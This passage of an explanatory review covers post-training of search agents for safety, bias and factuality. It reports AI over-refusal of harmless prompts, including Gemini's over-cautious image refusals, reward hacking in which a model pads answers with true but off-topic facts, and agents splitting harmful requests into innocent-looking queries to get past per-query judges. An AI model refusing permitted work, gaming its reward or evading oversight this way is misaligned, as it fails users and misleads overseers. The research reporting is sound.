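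The choice of Qwen probably made filtering look less effective than it generally is, because Qwen was unusually sensitive to on-topic pages in the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser. The re-run is consistent with this, since both filters helped the Llama agent more. The document filter reduced the Llama agent's harmful rate by 19%, compared with 13% for the Qwen agent, and the query filter reduced it by 25%, compared with 17%.

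Zhan and colleagues also left out stronger filters. Nawal and colleagues tested a safety classifier that read the request and the retrieved page together. It caught 86.1% of the harmful pairs and flagged none of the 488 harmless ones. When they replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, it caught only 35.0%, so its detections depended mostly on the request. Their output classifier outperformed their page filter, but with many false alarms. The comparison in *SafeSearch* shows that training can beat filters applied to queries and documents, but leaves open whether it beats a good classifier applied to requests or answers.

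Unlike training, filtering requires extra computation every time the agent runs. Shen and colleagues used a 120-billion-parameter model as their filter, which made the agent take up to 11.6 times as long to respond.

### How much of the gain comes from not searching?

The safety-trained 7B agent ran searches for 21.8% of the RRB requests, compared with 72.8% for the agent trained only for usefulness. On StrongREJECT, the shares were 4.9% and 68.6%. Searching tends to make these models less safe, so part of the safety improvement must come from searching less.

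Searching less can't be the only reason the trained agent is safer. Even without search, the original model gave harmful answers to 81.7% of the WildTeaming requests, while the trained agent did so for 1.9%. The training must also have made the agent's answers from memory much safer.

An agent that stops searching can still give harmful answers from memory. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a harmful request and a web address, and recorded whether each model fetched the page. Mistral-7B fetched it for only 7.8% of the requests, but it answered 64.5% of the remaining requests harmfully from memory, so its total harmful rate was 67.2%. A test that counted only answers written after a fetch would have reported a harmful rate of 7.8%.

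The same experiments give a reason to train the decision to search separately. In 33.6% of cases where a model fetched a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal. Training models to refuse in plain text reduced unsafe fetches in some models but didn't eliminate them.

Zhan and colleagues removed parts of their reward to find out what each part contributed. The table gives results for the 7B agent on RRB.

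| Reward for harmful requests | Harmful rate | Helpfulness of safe answers (1–4) | Requests searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 2.2% | 2.69 | 21.8% |
| No query scores | 8.9% | 2.42 | 41.9% |
| No helpfulness scores | 2.6% | 1.81 | 31.9% |
| Neither | 3.0% | 1.84 | 15.3% |

In the last row, a plain reward for safe answers made the agent nearly as safe as the full reward did, and safer on WildTeaming (0.3%). The agent achieved this largely through flat refusals, and it almost never searched on the other two test sets. The helpfulness scores turned those refusals into useful answers.

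The role of the query scores is less clear. In the worked episode, replacing the unsafe query with a safe one would have added only 0.02 to a total of about 1.5, so it is surprising that such a small term could cut the harmful rate from 8.9% to 2.2%. Adding the query scores also halved the number of searches when the helpfulness scores were present but doubled it when they weren't. Some of this could be chance variation between training runs. But Zhan and colleagues tried several weights for the query scores, and every positive weight gave safer and more helpful answers than zero.

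All these results come from agents with 3 or 7 billion parameters that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which holds far less dangerous material than the open web. The harmful training requests and one of the three test sets came from the same collection, WildTeaming. The 7B agent improved about as much on the other two sets, so it had learned more than the style of its training requests.

### Refusing harmless questions

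Safety training can make an agent refuse too much. Zhan and colleagues tested this with 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The safety-trained agent refused 12.1% of them, compared with 5.4% for the untrained agent and 1.0% for the one trained only for usefulness. When trained without the helpfulness scores, the safety-trained agent refused 27.3%.

Some of these refusals are debatable. One prompt asked which harmless compounds could imitate a dangerous reaction for a YouTube video. The agent declined to give that information but offered safe alternatives, and OR-Bench's rules count this as a refusal. Still, a search engine gets far more harmless questions than harmful ones, so an increase in refusals from 1% to 12% on borderline prompts could annoy many people.

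Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) built 2,970 test cases for *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, mixing harmless and harmful questions with harmless and harmful passages. For instance, a question about evaluating chest pain might come with two sound medical passages and one about faking a medical certificate. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew, and most often on chemistry questions.

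This is the reverse of a model answering harmful requests because the retrieved pages are harmless, but in both cases the model relies too much on the retrieved text when it should decide mainly from the request. Filtering documents may therefore help more against over-refusal than against harmful answers, though nobody has compared the two directly. The 53.4% may be too high for real searches, because the harmful passages were explicit instructions that a search engine would seldom return for such questions. The models also had to answer only from the passages, so some apparent refusals may have just meant that the answer wasn't there.

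Maskey and colleagues reduced refusals of harmless questions without further training. They averaged a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) over harmless questions it answered, and separately over those it refused. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction from refusing towards answering. They added a multiple of this direction to the activations at one layer for every token the model wrote, which cut Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero.

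A model that never refused anything would also score zero. Maskey and colleagues state that their method preserves legitimate refusals, but their main results cover only harmless questions. They also used part of the test set to choose the layer and strength of the adjustment, which may inflate the result. An operator would also need to test the method on harmful requests before using it.

### Training each step

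*COMPASS* extends safety training from final answers and queries to every step the agent takes, including the notes it extracts from the pages it finds. An agent can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking queries and combine the results at the end. A judge that evaluates one query at a time will miss this.

Shen and colleagues start from 2,000 harmful requests and explore many sequences of steps the agent could take for each. A second model scores each step by how well it advances the harmful goal while appearing innocent, and the exploration focuses on the high-scoring steps. When a sequence ends in a harmful answer, the software finds the first risky step and the agent writes a safer version of it. Direct preference optimisation uses this pair to train the agent to prefer the safer version. Other pairs cover later steps and the final answer.

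This took about 22 hours of processor time, compared with 175 for the SafeSearch training method, and used a sixth as many harmful requests. Safety improved by only 2 points on Qwen but by 10 points on Llama. The Llama agent was safer than the original model without search, which neither filter achieved. The tests again used small models and the 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

Yang and colleagues take a cheaper approach that needs no harmful training requests. Before training, they find a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful queries from harmless ones. During ordinary training on factual questions, the reward becomes:

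reward = score for the answer − λ × max(0, p)

Here p measures how far the activations at the start of a query point in the harmful direction, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Only about 10% of the harmless queries for Qwen and 14% for Llama received any penalty, yet the queries in the stress test became as safe as the starting model's, with little loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computation. A penalty on a random direction had no effect. When the researchers trained on harmful requests alone, with the penalty and no reward for correct answers, the model stopped searching or sent the literal word "query" to the search engine.

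Yang and colleagues tested their fix with the same stress test that had revealed the loss of safety, and they haven't tried attacks designed to get around the penalty. Their method also aims only to preserve the safety the model had before it learned to search well. Preserving the safety of the untrained 7B Qwen agent in Zhan and colleagues' tests would still mean harmful answers to more than a quarter of the RRB requests.

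## Does post-training remove bias, and whose standard does it apply?

Post-training removes most of the prejudice a model expresses when asked directly about a group, but much less of the prejudice in what the model associates with the group or decides about its members.

Correcting bias also means deciding what a fair answer is, and people disagree about that far more than about whether a model should explain how to make poison gas. The companies that train the models mostly decide, though governments have begun to take an interest.

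### Explicit and implicit bias

Explicit bias is what a model says about a group when asked directly. Implicit bias is what it associates with a group, or decides about its members, when the prompt only hints at the group. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, gives the question "Are men better at leadership?" as an example. A model may well reject the premise and warn against gender bias, yet still assign the senior job to Ben and the junior one to Julia. The terms come from psychology, but here they describe only how the tester asks, not anything unconscious in the model.

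In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) hinted at a writer's race only through grammar and spelling. One of their two data sets contained 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. For example, a model might be given "I be so happy when I wake up" or "I am so happy when I wake up". They then measured which adjectives, jobs and verdicts 12 models, up to GPT-4, predicted for the writer.

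The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than writers of standard English. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

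Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, to see what the feedback had changed. They scored the adjectives each model linked most strongly with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive).

| How the prompt indicated the group | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It named African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| It only quoted the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

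The improvement is statistically reliable in the first row but not in the second. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out and train away the racism that people recognise, while the common feedback data sets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, a different team from the one behind *Constitutional AI*, adapted a psychological test of word associations. The model gets a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two group labels after each. For the labels "girl" and "boy" and a list of school subjects, the score is:

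bias = (share of girl's words that are humanities) + (share of boy's words that are sciences) − 1

A score of 0 means no stereotyping and 1 means complete stereotyping. In one run, GPT-4 assigned five humanities and two sciences to "girl", and two humanities and five sciences to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. With the labels "black" and "white", it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

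GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on existing tests of explicit bias. When a question from the BBQ test didn't contain enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. But Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight aligned models. *PNAS* published a later version of the study in 2025.

Few people ask a search engine to sort a word list, so the researchers also tested decisions. In one test, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to give the white candidate the executive post. These decision biases were weaker than the word associations, but they also appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The models declined to answer in only about 20% of the tests.

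Larger models tended to show stronger associations. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which ran 12,000 such tests in medical settings, reports a similar result, with average scores of 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. A larger model has learned more about how people use words, including stereotypes.

Post-training seems to reduce some biases that the prompt doesn't mention. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models wrote completions that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the tuned models did. Training may have been able to reduce this bias because it is plainly visible in the text.

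### Did alignment make it worse?

A comparison between two OpenAI releases can't isolate the effect of alignment, because the models may differ in other ways. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a better comparison, between the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pre-training. They wrote 9,232 prompts about three stereotypes that link Black people with negativity, guilt and weapons. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed with a link. In the implicit ones, they asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with others such as "revolver" and "wallet".

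Alignment cut agreement with the explicit statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, where an unbiased model would score 50%, the share of stereotyped matches rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

Sun and colleagues think that the aligned model had stopped reading "black" and "white" as races when the context was ambiguous, so whatever it had learned about avoiding racism had no effect. Several findings support this. Adding a prefix that explicitly identified the words as colours hardly changed the result (93.6%). In the smaller 8B model, the internal activations for the two words resembled those for colours. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about race reduced the share of stereotyped matches from 97.3% to 71.2%.

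The same evidence weakens the claim that alignment increased racial bias. If the model processes "black" as a colour, pairing it with gloomy words may reflect colour symbolism more than racial bias. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model made the stereotyped match 38.5% of the time, below the unbiased 50%. The study supports the conclusion that safety training depends on a recognisable cue more strongly than the conclusion that it made Llama more racist. Colour symbolism can't explain what Hofmann's team found, because they tested dialect, which is a subtler cue than a name.

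### Newer models

Newer models often reason in writing before they answer, which may help them identify what a question is about. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeats the word-association test on models from 2024 and 2025, with and without reasoning. It covers 15 stereotypes and runs each test 50 times.

| Models | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
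|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The original finding therefore held for every model when it answered without reasoning first. Reasoning removed about 70% of the bias in two model families and almost none in the others. Claude provides the cleanest comparison because the researchers changed only its reasoning setting, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models. Llama had no such setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

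Reasoning weakened only some learned associations. Apsel and Jones also tested words like "cause", which are neutral in themselves but usually appear near bad things (damage, illness), and reasoning did not reduce the models' negative associations with these words. It also made almost no difference to the skin-tone test, which used "dark" and "light", words with ordinary meanings that aren't about people. Reasoning may help a model recognise a stereotype and then apply what its developers trained it to do about stereotypes. If so, the benefit depends on that training, which could explain the differences between companies.

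Dialect bias has persisted too. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a mini version of GPT-4 rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated the tweets separately, they nearly always favoured standard English. The differences were mostly small to moderate, and largest for how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated the tweet seemed. The models may have been reacting partly to informal spelling, but that explains the differences in intelligence or politeness ratings less well.

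The gap grew when the models rated both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size increased by about half. People often use search to compare neighbourhoods, job candidates or schools, so a bias that is barely measurable in separate answers may decide which option ranks first.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the side-by-side gap even larger for DeepSeek and GPT. Kondapally and colleagues think this contradicts the earlier finding that models behave well when the group is explicit. But Hofmann's team named African Americans, while this test named only a dialect. A model may have learned to be careful when the group is named but not when only the dialect is.

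Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from Llama by fine-tuning it to give the other version of each tweet the same score it had given the standard English version. When the model rated the two versions separately, its ratings became fairer for about half of the traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied more from run to run.

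### Does retrieval bring bias back?

None of these tests gave the models any documents. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with document collections and controlled the share of biased examples. A collection with 20% biased examples was enough to produce biased answers. Removing examples of well-known biases didn't fully protect the groups those biases target, because examples biased about nationality, for instance, could still affect answers about race or gender.

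Most surprisingly, fairness fell even when Hu and colleagues had removed every biased example. They explain that the retrieved text made the models more confident, so the models more often picked an answer instead of saying "I do not know", which is a mistake on an ambiguous question about two people.

However, the documents in this test were unlike web pages. For the question-answering task, Hu and colleagues made them from the test's own questions and answers. Each fair document was a question with enough information to identify the correct person, followed by that person. A model that retrieves five of these is in effect given five worked examples in which the correct answer names someone. It isn't clear that an encyclopedia article would have the same effect.

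Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, used longer and more natural passages and got the opposite result. They gave Llama-3-8B five passages of up to 250 words, from Wikipedia or a large web crawl, and scored its bias on three standard tests combined, where lower scores are better.

| How the model answered | No documents | Wikipedia | Web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
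| After step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

When the model answered directly, retrieval reduced bias for nine of the ten kinds Parihar and Cheng list, all except socioeconomic status. They believe that varied context interrupts the model's habitual associations. When the model also reasoned step by step, retrieval increased bias. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be noise, but the change between the two rows is large and appears with both collections.

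These results may differ because Yu and colleagues' agents, whose stereotype scores worsened with search, looked up the stereotype itself, while many of the passages in the Llama test were probably only loosely related to it. The effect of retrieval on bias seems to depend on the documents and the task, so an operator can't assume that adding sources will reduce or increase bias. Step-by-step prompting also failed to help Llama in the word-association test. Neither study of reasoning covers a recent GPT or Claude model that reasons over retrieved pages, which is the combination closest to a current search product.

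### Balancing a list and balancing an answer

If someone searches for what a nurse's working day is like, a conventional search engine might return ten profiles, eight of women and two of men. Anyone can count them, and an operator who thinks the mix is unfair can rerank the results without changing the pages themselves.

A generated answer about one imaginary nurse must use "she" or "he" unless it avoids gendered pronouns. Suppose the model writes "she" 90% of the time and "he" the other 10%. Neither answer is objectionable on its own, so there is no reason to reward one pronoun more than the other. If the rewards are equal, the factor exp(reward/β) is the same for both answers, and the ratio between them stays at 9 to 1. Turning sampling off makes the imbalance worse, because the model then writes "she" every time.

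Developers could give answers with "he" a higher reward. To get an even split, the bonus would have to be β × log 9, or about 2.2β. But the same bonus would distort answers to other prompts. On a prompt where the model was already even-handed, the model would now produce nine men for every woman. If it gets Florence Nightingale's sex wrong once in 1,000 answers, the bonus would raise that to about nine in 1,000.

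A better correction would score a whole batch of answers to the same prompt, or compare answers to paired prompts, as the dialect fine-tuning did. Both need more answers per training step, and someone has to decide which prompts should have an even split. An even split isn't obviously right for nurses, since most nurses are women.

Balance across many answers is also the wrong goal for political disputes. If half the answers to a question about rent control argued for it and half against, they would be balanced overall, but each reader would get only one side. Each answer needs to be balanced, as answers more often were in the aligned Llama 2 that Lake and colleagues tested. Even a balanced answer can mislead. Mitra and colleagues count it as a harm when a system treats perspectives as equally valid without regard to historical context or differences in power.

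### When Google over-corrected

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and some of the images showed Black or Asian soldiers. Others asked for popes, Vikings or the American founders and got similar results. The chatbot also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Within days, Google stopped it from generating images of people.

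Prabhakar Raghavan, then Google's senior vice president in charge of search, explained the failure in a blog post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with earlier image generators. Because people all over the world use the feature, Google wanted a request for football players or dog walkers to produce a range of people. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

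The first fault is the Nightingale problem, this time in image generation. A correction that was reasonable for "a person walking a dog" was also applied to prompts with a historically correct answer. The second is ordinary over-refusal. Raghavan didn't specify whether "tuning" meant training the model or adding instructions to users' prompts, so the case is firm evidence of over-correction but not of a fault in post-training itself. Google restored the ability to generate images of people about six months later, with a newer model and for paying users first.

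Hu and colleagues use the episode to illustrate their argument that companies tend to focus on the biases the public talks about and leave less prominent ones alone.

### Who decides what counts as fair?

Mitra and colleagues object mainly to who makes these choices. Training on human feedback presupposes some idea of desirable values, and in practice the developer supplies it, though no set of values is universally accepted. Alignment concentrates power when a few companies decide, without democratic or civil oversight, what a widely used source of information will and won't say. Mitra and colleagues also doubt that the companies have all the necessary expertise in-house. They stress that their argument is against leaving platforms in sole control of content moderation, not against moderation itself.

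Search companies already had much of this power, because ranking determines what people see. But readers can still find low-ranked pages by looking further down the list, whereas a generated answer doesn't show which alternatives the training made unlikely.

The position paper *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) argues that the risk remains even if every model behaves as intended, because journalists, officials and ordinary voters may all rely on a few similarly trained models. Its argument uses Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 instead repeat the answer of one model that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

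Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that voters have never been fully independent, since they read the same newspapers. But the researchers see two differences between AI systems and newspapers. People use AI systems throughout the day for many purposes, and the conversations are private, so no rival can publicly correct an error as one newspaper corrects another.

They also worry about governments, because most countries can't train a leading model and have to rent one. A ministry that does so also adopts the developer's rules about which topics are acceptable and which framings are legitimate. They recommend that public bodies run several models in parallel, compare the answers and keep the ability to change supplier.

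The paper is an argument and doesn't measure the effect on public opinion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, that models flatter each user and harden existing views, and they concede that it is hard to predict which danger will dominate. Some critics expect societies to adapt, as they did to the printing press, but the researchers reply that AI is developing too fast for that.

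### The developers' case

Developers can answer that no model is neutral, because a developer who declines to choose a standard accepts whatever standard the web supplies. They therefore argue for choosing one in public. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Anyone can read these rules and complain when a model breaks them.

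In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project also asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, and Anthropic trained a small model on the results. It showed less bias on BBQ than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as capable. This provided some of the participation that Mitra and colleagues want, but Anthropic still ran the process, only Americans took part, and the model was a research project.

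The case also rests on developers' tests. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI describes using about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from several political positions, to test for faults such as giving one side more coverage or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. It measured about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests for the same thing from opposing political sides and checked whether the model handled both equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

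Paired prompts are a sensible test because they reveal a slant that no single answer would. But each company wrote its own test and graded it with its own model, and the pairs mostly follow the American left-right divide. The tests also measure equal treatment rather than accuracy, so a model could pass by writing equally fluent essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism.

### When a government sets the standard

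In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites the altered images of popes, founders and Vikings as a reason to act. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

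In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from suppliers, including a usage policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures.

There is a reasonable case for the order. A government is entitled to set conditions for what it buys, the rules don't apply to products sold to the public, and suppliers can comply largely through disclosure, without handing over the model itself. The order also demands openness about built-in judgments, much as critics of the companies have. But it names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology to keep out, and a government that decides which views count as ideology is setting a standard of its own. Because maintaining a separate model for one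 customer is costly, the terms could also influence what everybody else gets.

China's rules apply to services offered to the public and go much further. Since 2023, they have required generated content to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate. Censored training data could explain some of the errors, but models mostly learn to refuse in post-training.

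In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to remove its censorship. Perplexity's staff listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, built a classifier to find user queries about them, and collected about 40,000 prompts in several languages. They then trained R1 on these prompts paired with factual answers. Perplexity reported that the new model answered questions about subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre, and did as well as the original at mathematics and reasoning.

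Perplexity's staff chose the topics and answers used to retrain R1, so on one view the company only replaced Beijing's standard with its own. But much of what R1 had suppressed was a matter of record, and outsiders can check an account of Tiananmen against witnesses, photographs and documents. The objection has more force for topics such as rent control, where outsiders can't check in the same way whether an answer treats each side fairly. On those topics, the retraining data could reflect the company's opinions as easily as the original data reflected the Chinese Communist Party's.

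The repair was also fragile. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues searched for subjects that models refuse to discuss. The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 resisted their attempts to restore the censorship, but some of the old refusals returned when they tested a compressed copy, in which software had rounded the model's numbers to save memory.

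## Can post-training make answers true?

Post-training can make a model state far fewer falsehoods, mostly by teaching it to leave out claims it would probably get wrong. It adds little new knowledge, and it is only as reliable as the pages or stored answers used to compute the reward.

No program can look up whether a whole paragraph is true, so developers have to reward a proxy for truth. Truth still looks like an easier target than fairness, because a date or a dosage is right or wrong whoever judges it.

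### Why models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates. The researchers trace such errors to pre-training and to how developers grade models afterwards.

A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name or job indicates when they were born. The date therefore has to appear in the model's training text, preferably often. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but an obscure person's may appear only once, in an obituary.

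The proof compares writing with the simpler task of sorting valid statements from errors. Any language model can do this sorting, if imperfectly, by classing a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. When no pattern separates a person's true birthday from the 364 false ones, the model sorts badly, so it also writes false birthdays, even if every document it was trained on was correct.

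For facts without a pattern, they derive a lower limit that depends mainly on a simple count:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of those examples whose fact appears exactly once, and m is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20% of those mentions are the only mention of that person's birthday. The second and third terms total about 2 percentage points, so a base model with a δ near zero would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

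The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many are missing. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this. If a fifth of a large sample consists of items seen only once, about a fifth of future draws will be items missing from the sample.

The limit doesn't make falsehoods inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a correct database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never be wrong. Its δ would be large, and a model's δ can also be large after post-training, because training no longer aims to match the training text. Models also repeat errors from that text, but Kalai and colleagues note that post-training already reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

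### Why models keep guessing

Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way.

They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0, but a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

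p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3). At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the expected score is +0.6, so the model should guess, and it should do so even at 1% confidence.

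The same arithmetic applies when developers use right-or-wrong scores as rewards in training. Search helps when it finds the answer, but when it finds nothing useful, guessing still scores higher on average than saying so.

### Early training with sources

Early models trained to answer with sources learned from human judgment. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and quote from the pages it found. It learned first by imitating people who used the same text-only browser, then from people's choices between pairs of answers with references. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) learned from similar choices to support its answers with word-for-word quotations, and it could decline to answer when its reward model gave a low score. These systems made answers easier to check, but a quotation doesn't show raters whether the page is right, and citations can also mislead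 them.

Tian and colleagues (2023) replaced the raters with automatic scores. A model wrote several answers to each question, and software scored them either by checking their claims against Wikipedia or by measuring the model's confidence in them. Direct preference optimisation then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. More recent methods mostly use reinforcement learning, so the fact-checking continues on new answers as the model changes.

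### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for wrong answers to the training reward. A language model compares each short answer with a stored correct one. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an admission of uncertainty 0, which is Kalai's rule with t = 0.5.

The training algorithm is GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a group contains one right answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". The rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 0, which average −0.25, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely. If instead two answers are right and one is wrong, the average is +0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it gets wrong more often than right.

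Wei and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on four, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B. The right-or-wrong reward gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions.

| Documents | Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
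| No | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Documents alone didn't reduce how often Llama gave wrong answers. It got more questions right, but it also attempted more of them. Qwen2.5-7B improved more, with its wrong answers falling from 61.4% to 46.5%. When Llama had documents, TruthRL cut its wrong answers by about two thirds and increased its correct ones.

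The right-or-wrong reward produced 7.8 points more correct answers than TruthRL, but also 28.9 points more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 27% as much harm as a right answer does good. It might therefore suit questions about film trivia, but surely not questions about drug doses.

Developers can adjust this balance. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining to 0.5, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 75% confidence. On one of the four sets, when the model was given documents, wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8% and correct ones from 56.6% to 50.5%. But TruthRL applies the same threshold to every question. If the prompt included the threshold, as Kalai and colleagues suggest for tests, a single model could in principle use a higher one for questions about medicine than for questions about films.

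### Checking long answers

People often want a few paragraphs from a search, and there is usually no reference answer to check them against. A long answer can also be partly true. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) therefore score each answer claim by claim during training.

1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. Google searches fetch evidence for each claim.
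3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

The original software took about two minutes per answer, too slow for a training run that needs thousands of checks. The researchers, most of them at Meta, got it below five seconds by running the steps in parallel. Their reward is:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

T is the number of claims, and F is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights given to detail and relevance.

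The extra terms are there because models can learn to raise the share of supported claims without giving better answers, for example by saying very little or changing the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

The table shows how different versions of the reward changed Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six tests. The model answered without search.

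| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the best factual scores padded its answers with true but general statements, so the judge rated them lowest. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version rewarded for both support and relevance as their main model. Its answers stay on the subject and are only slightly less accurate than those of the version rewarded for support alone.

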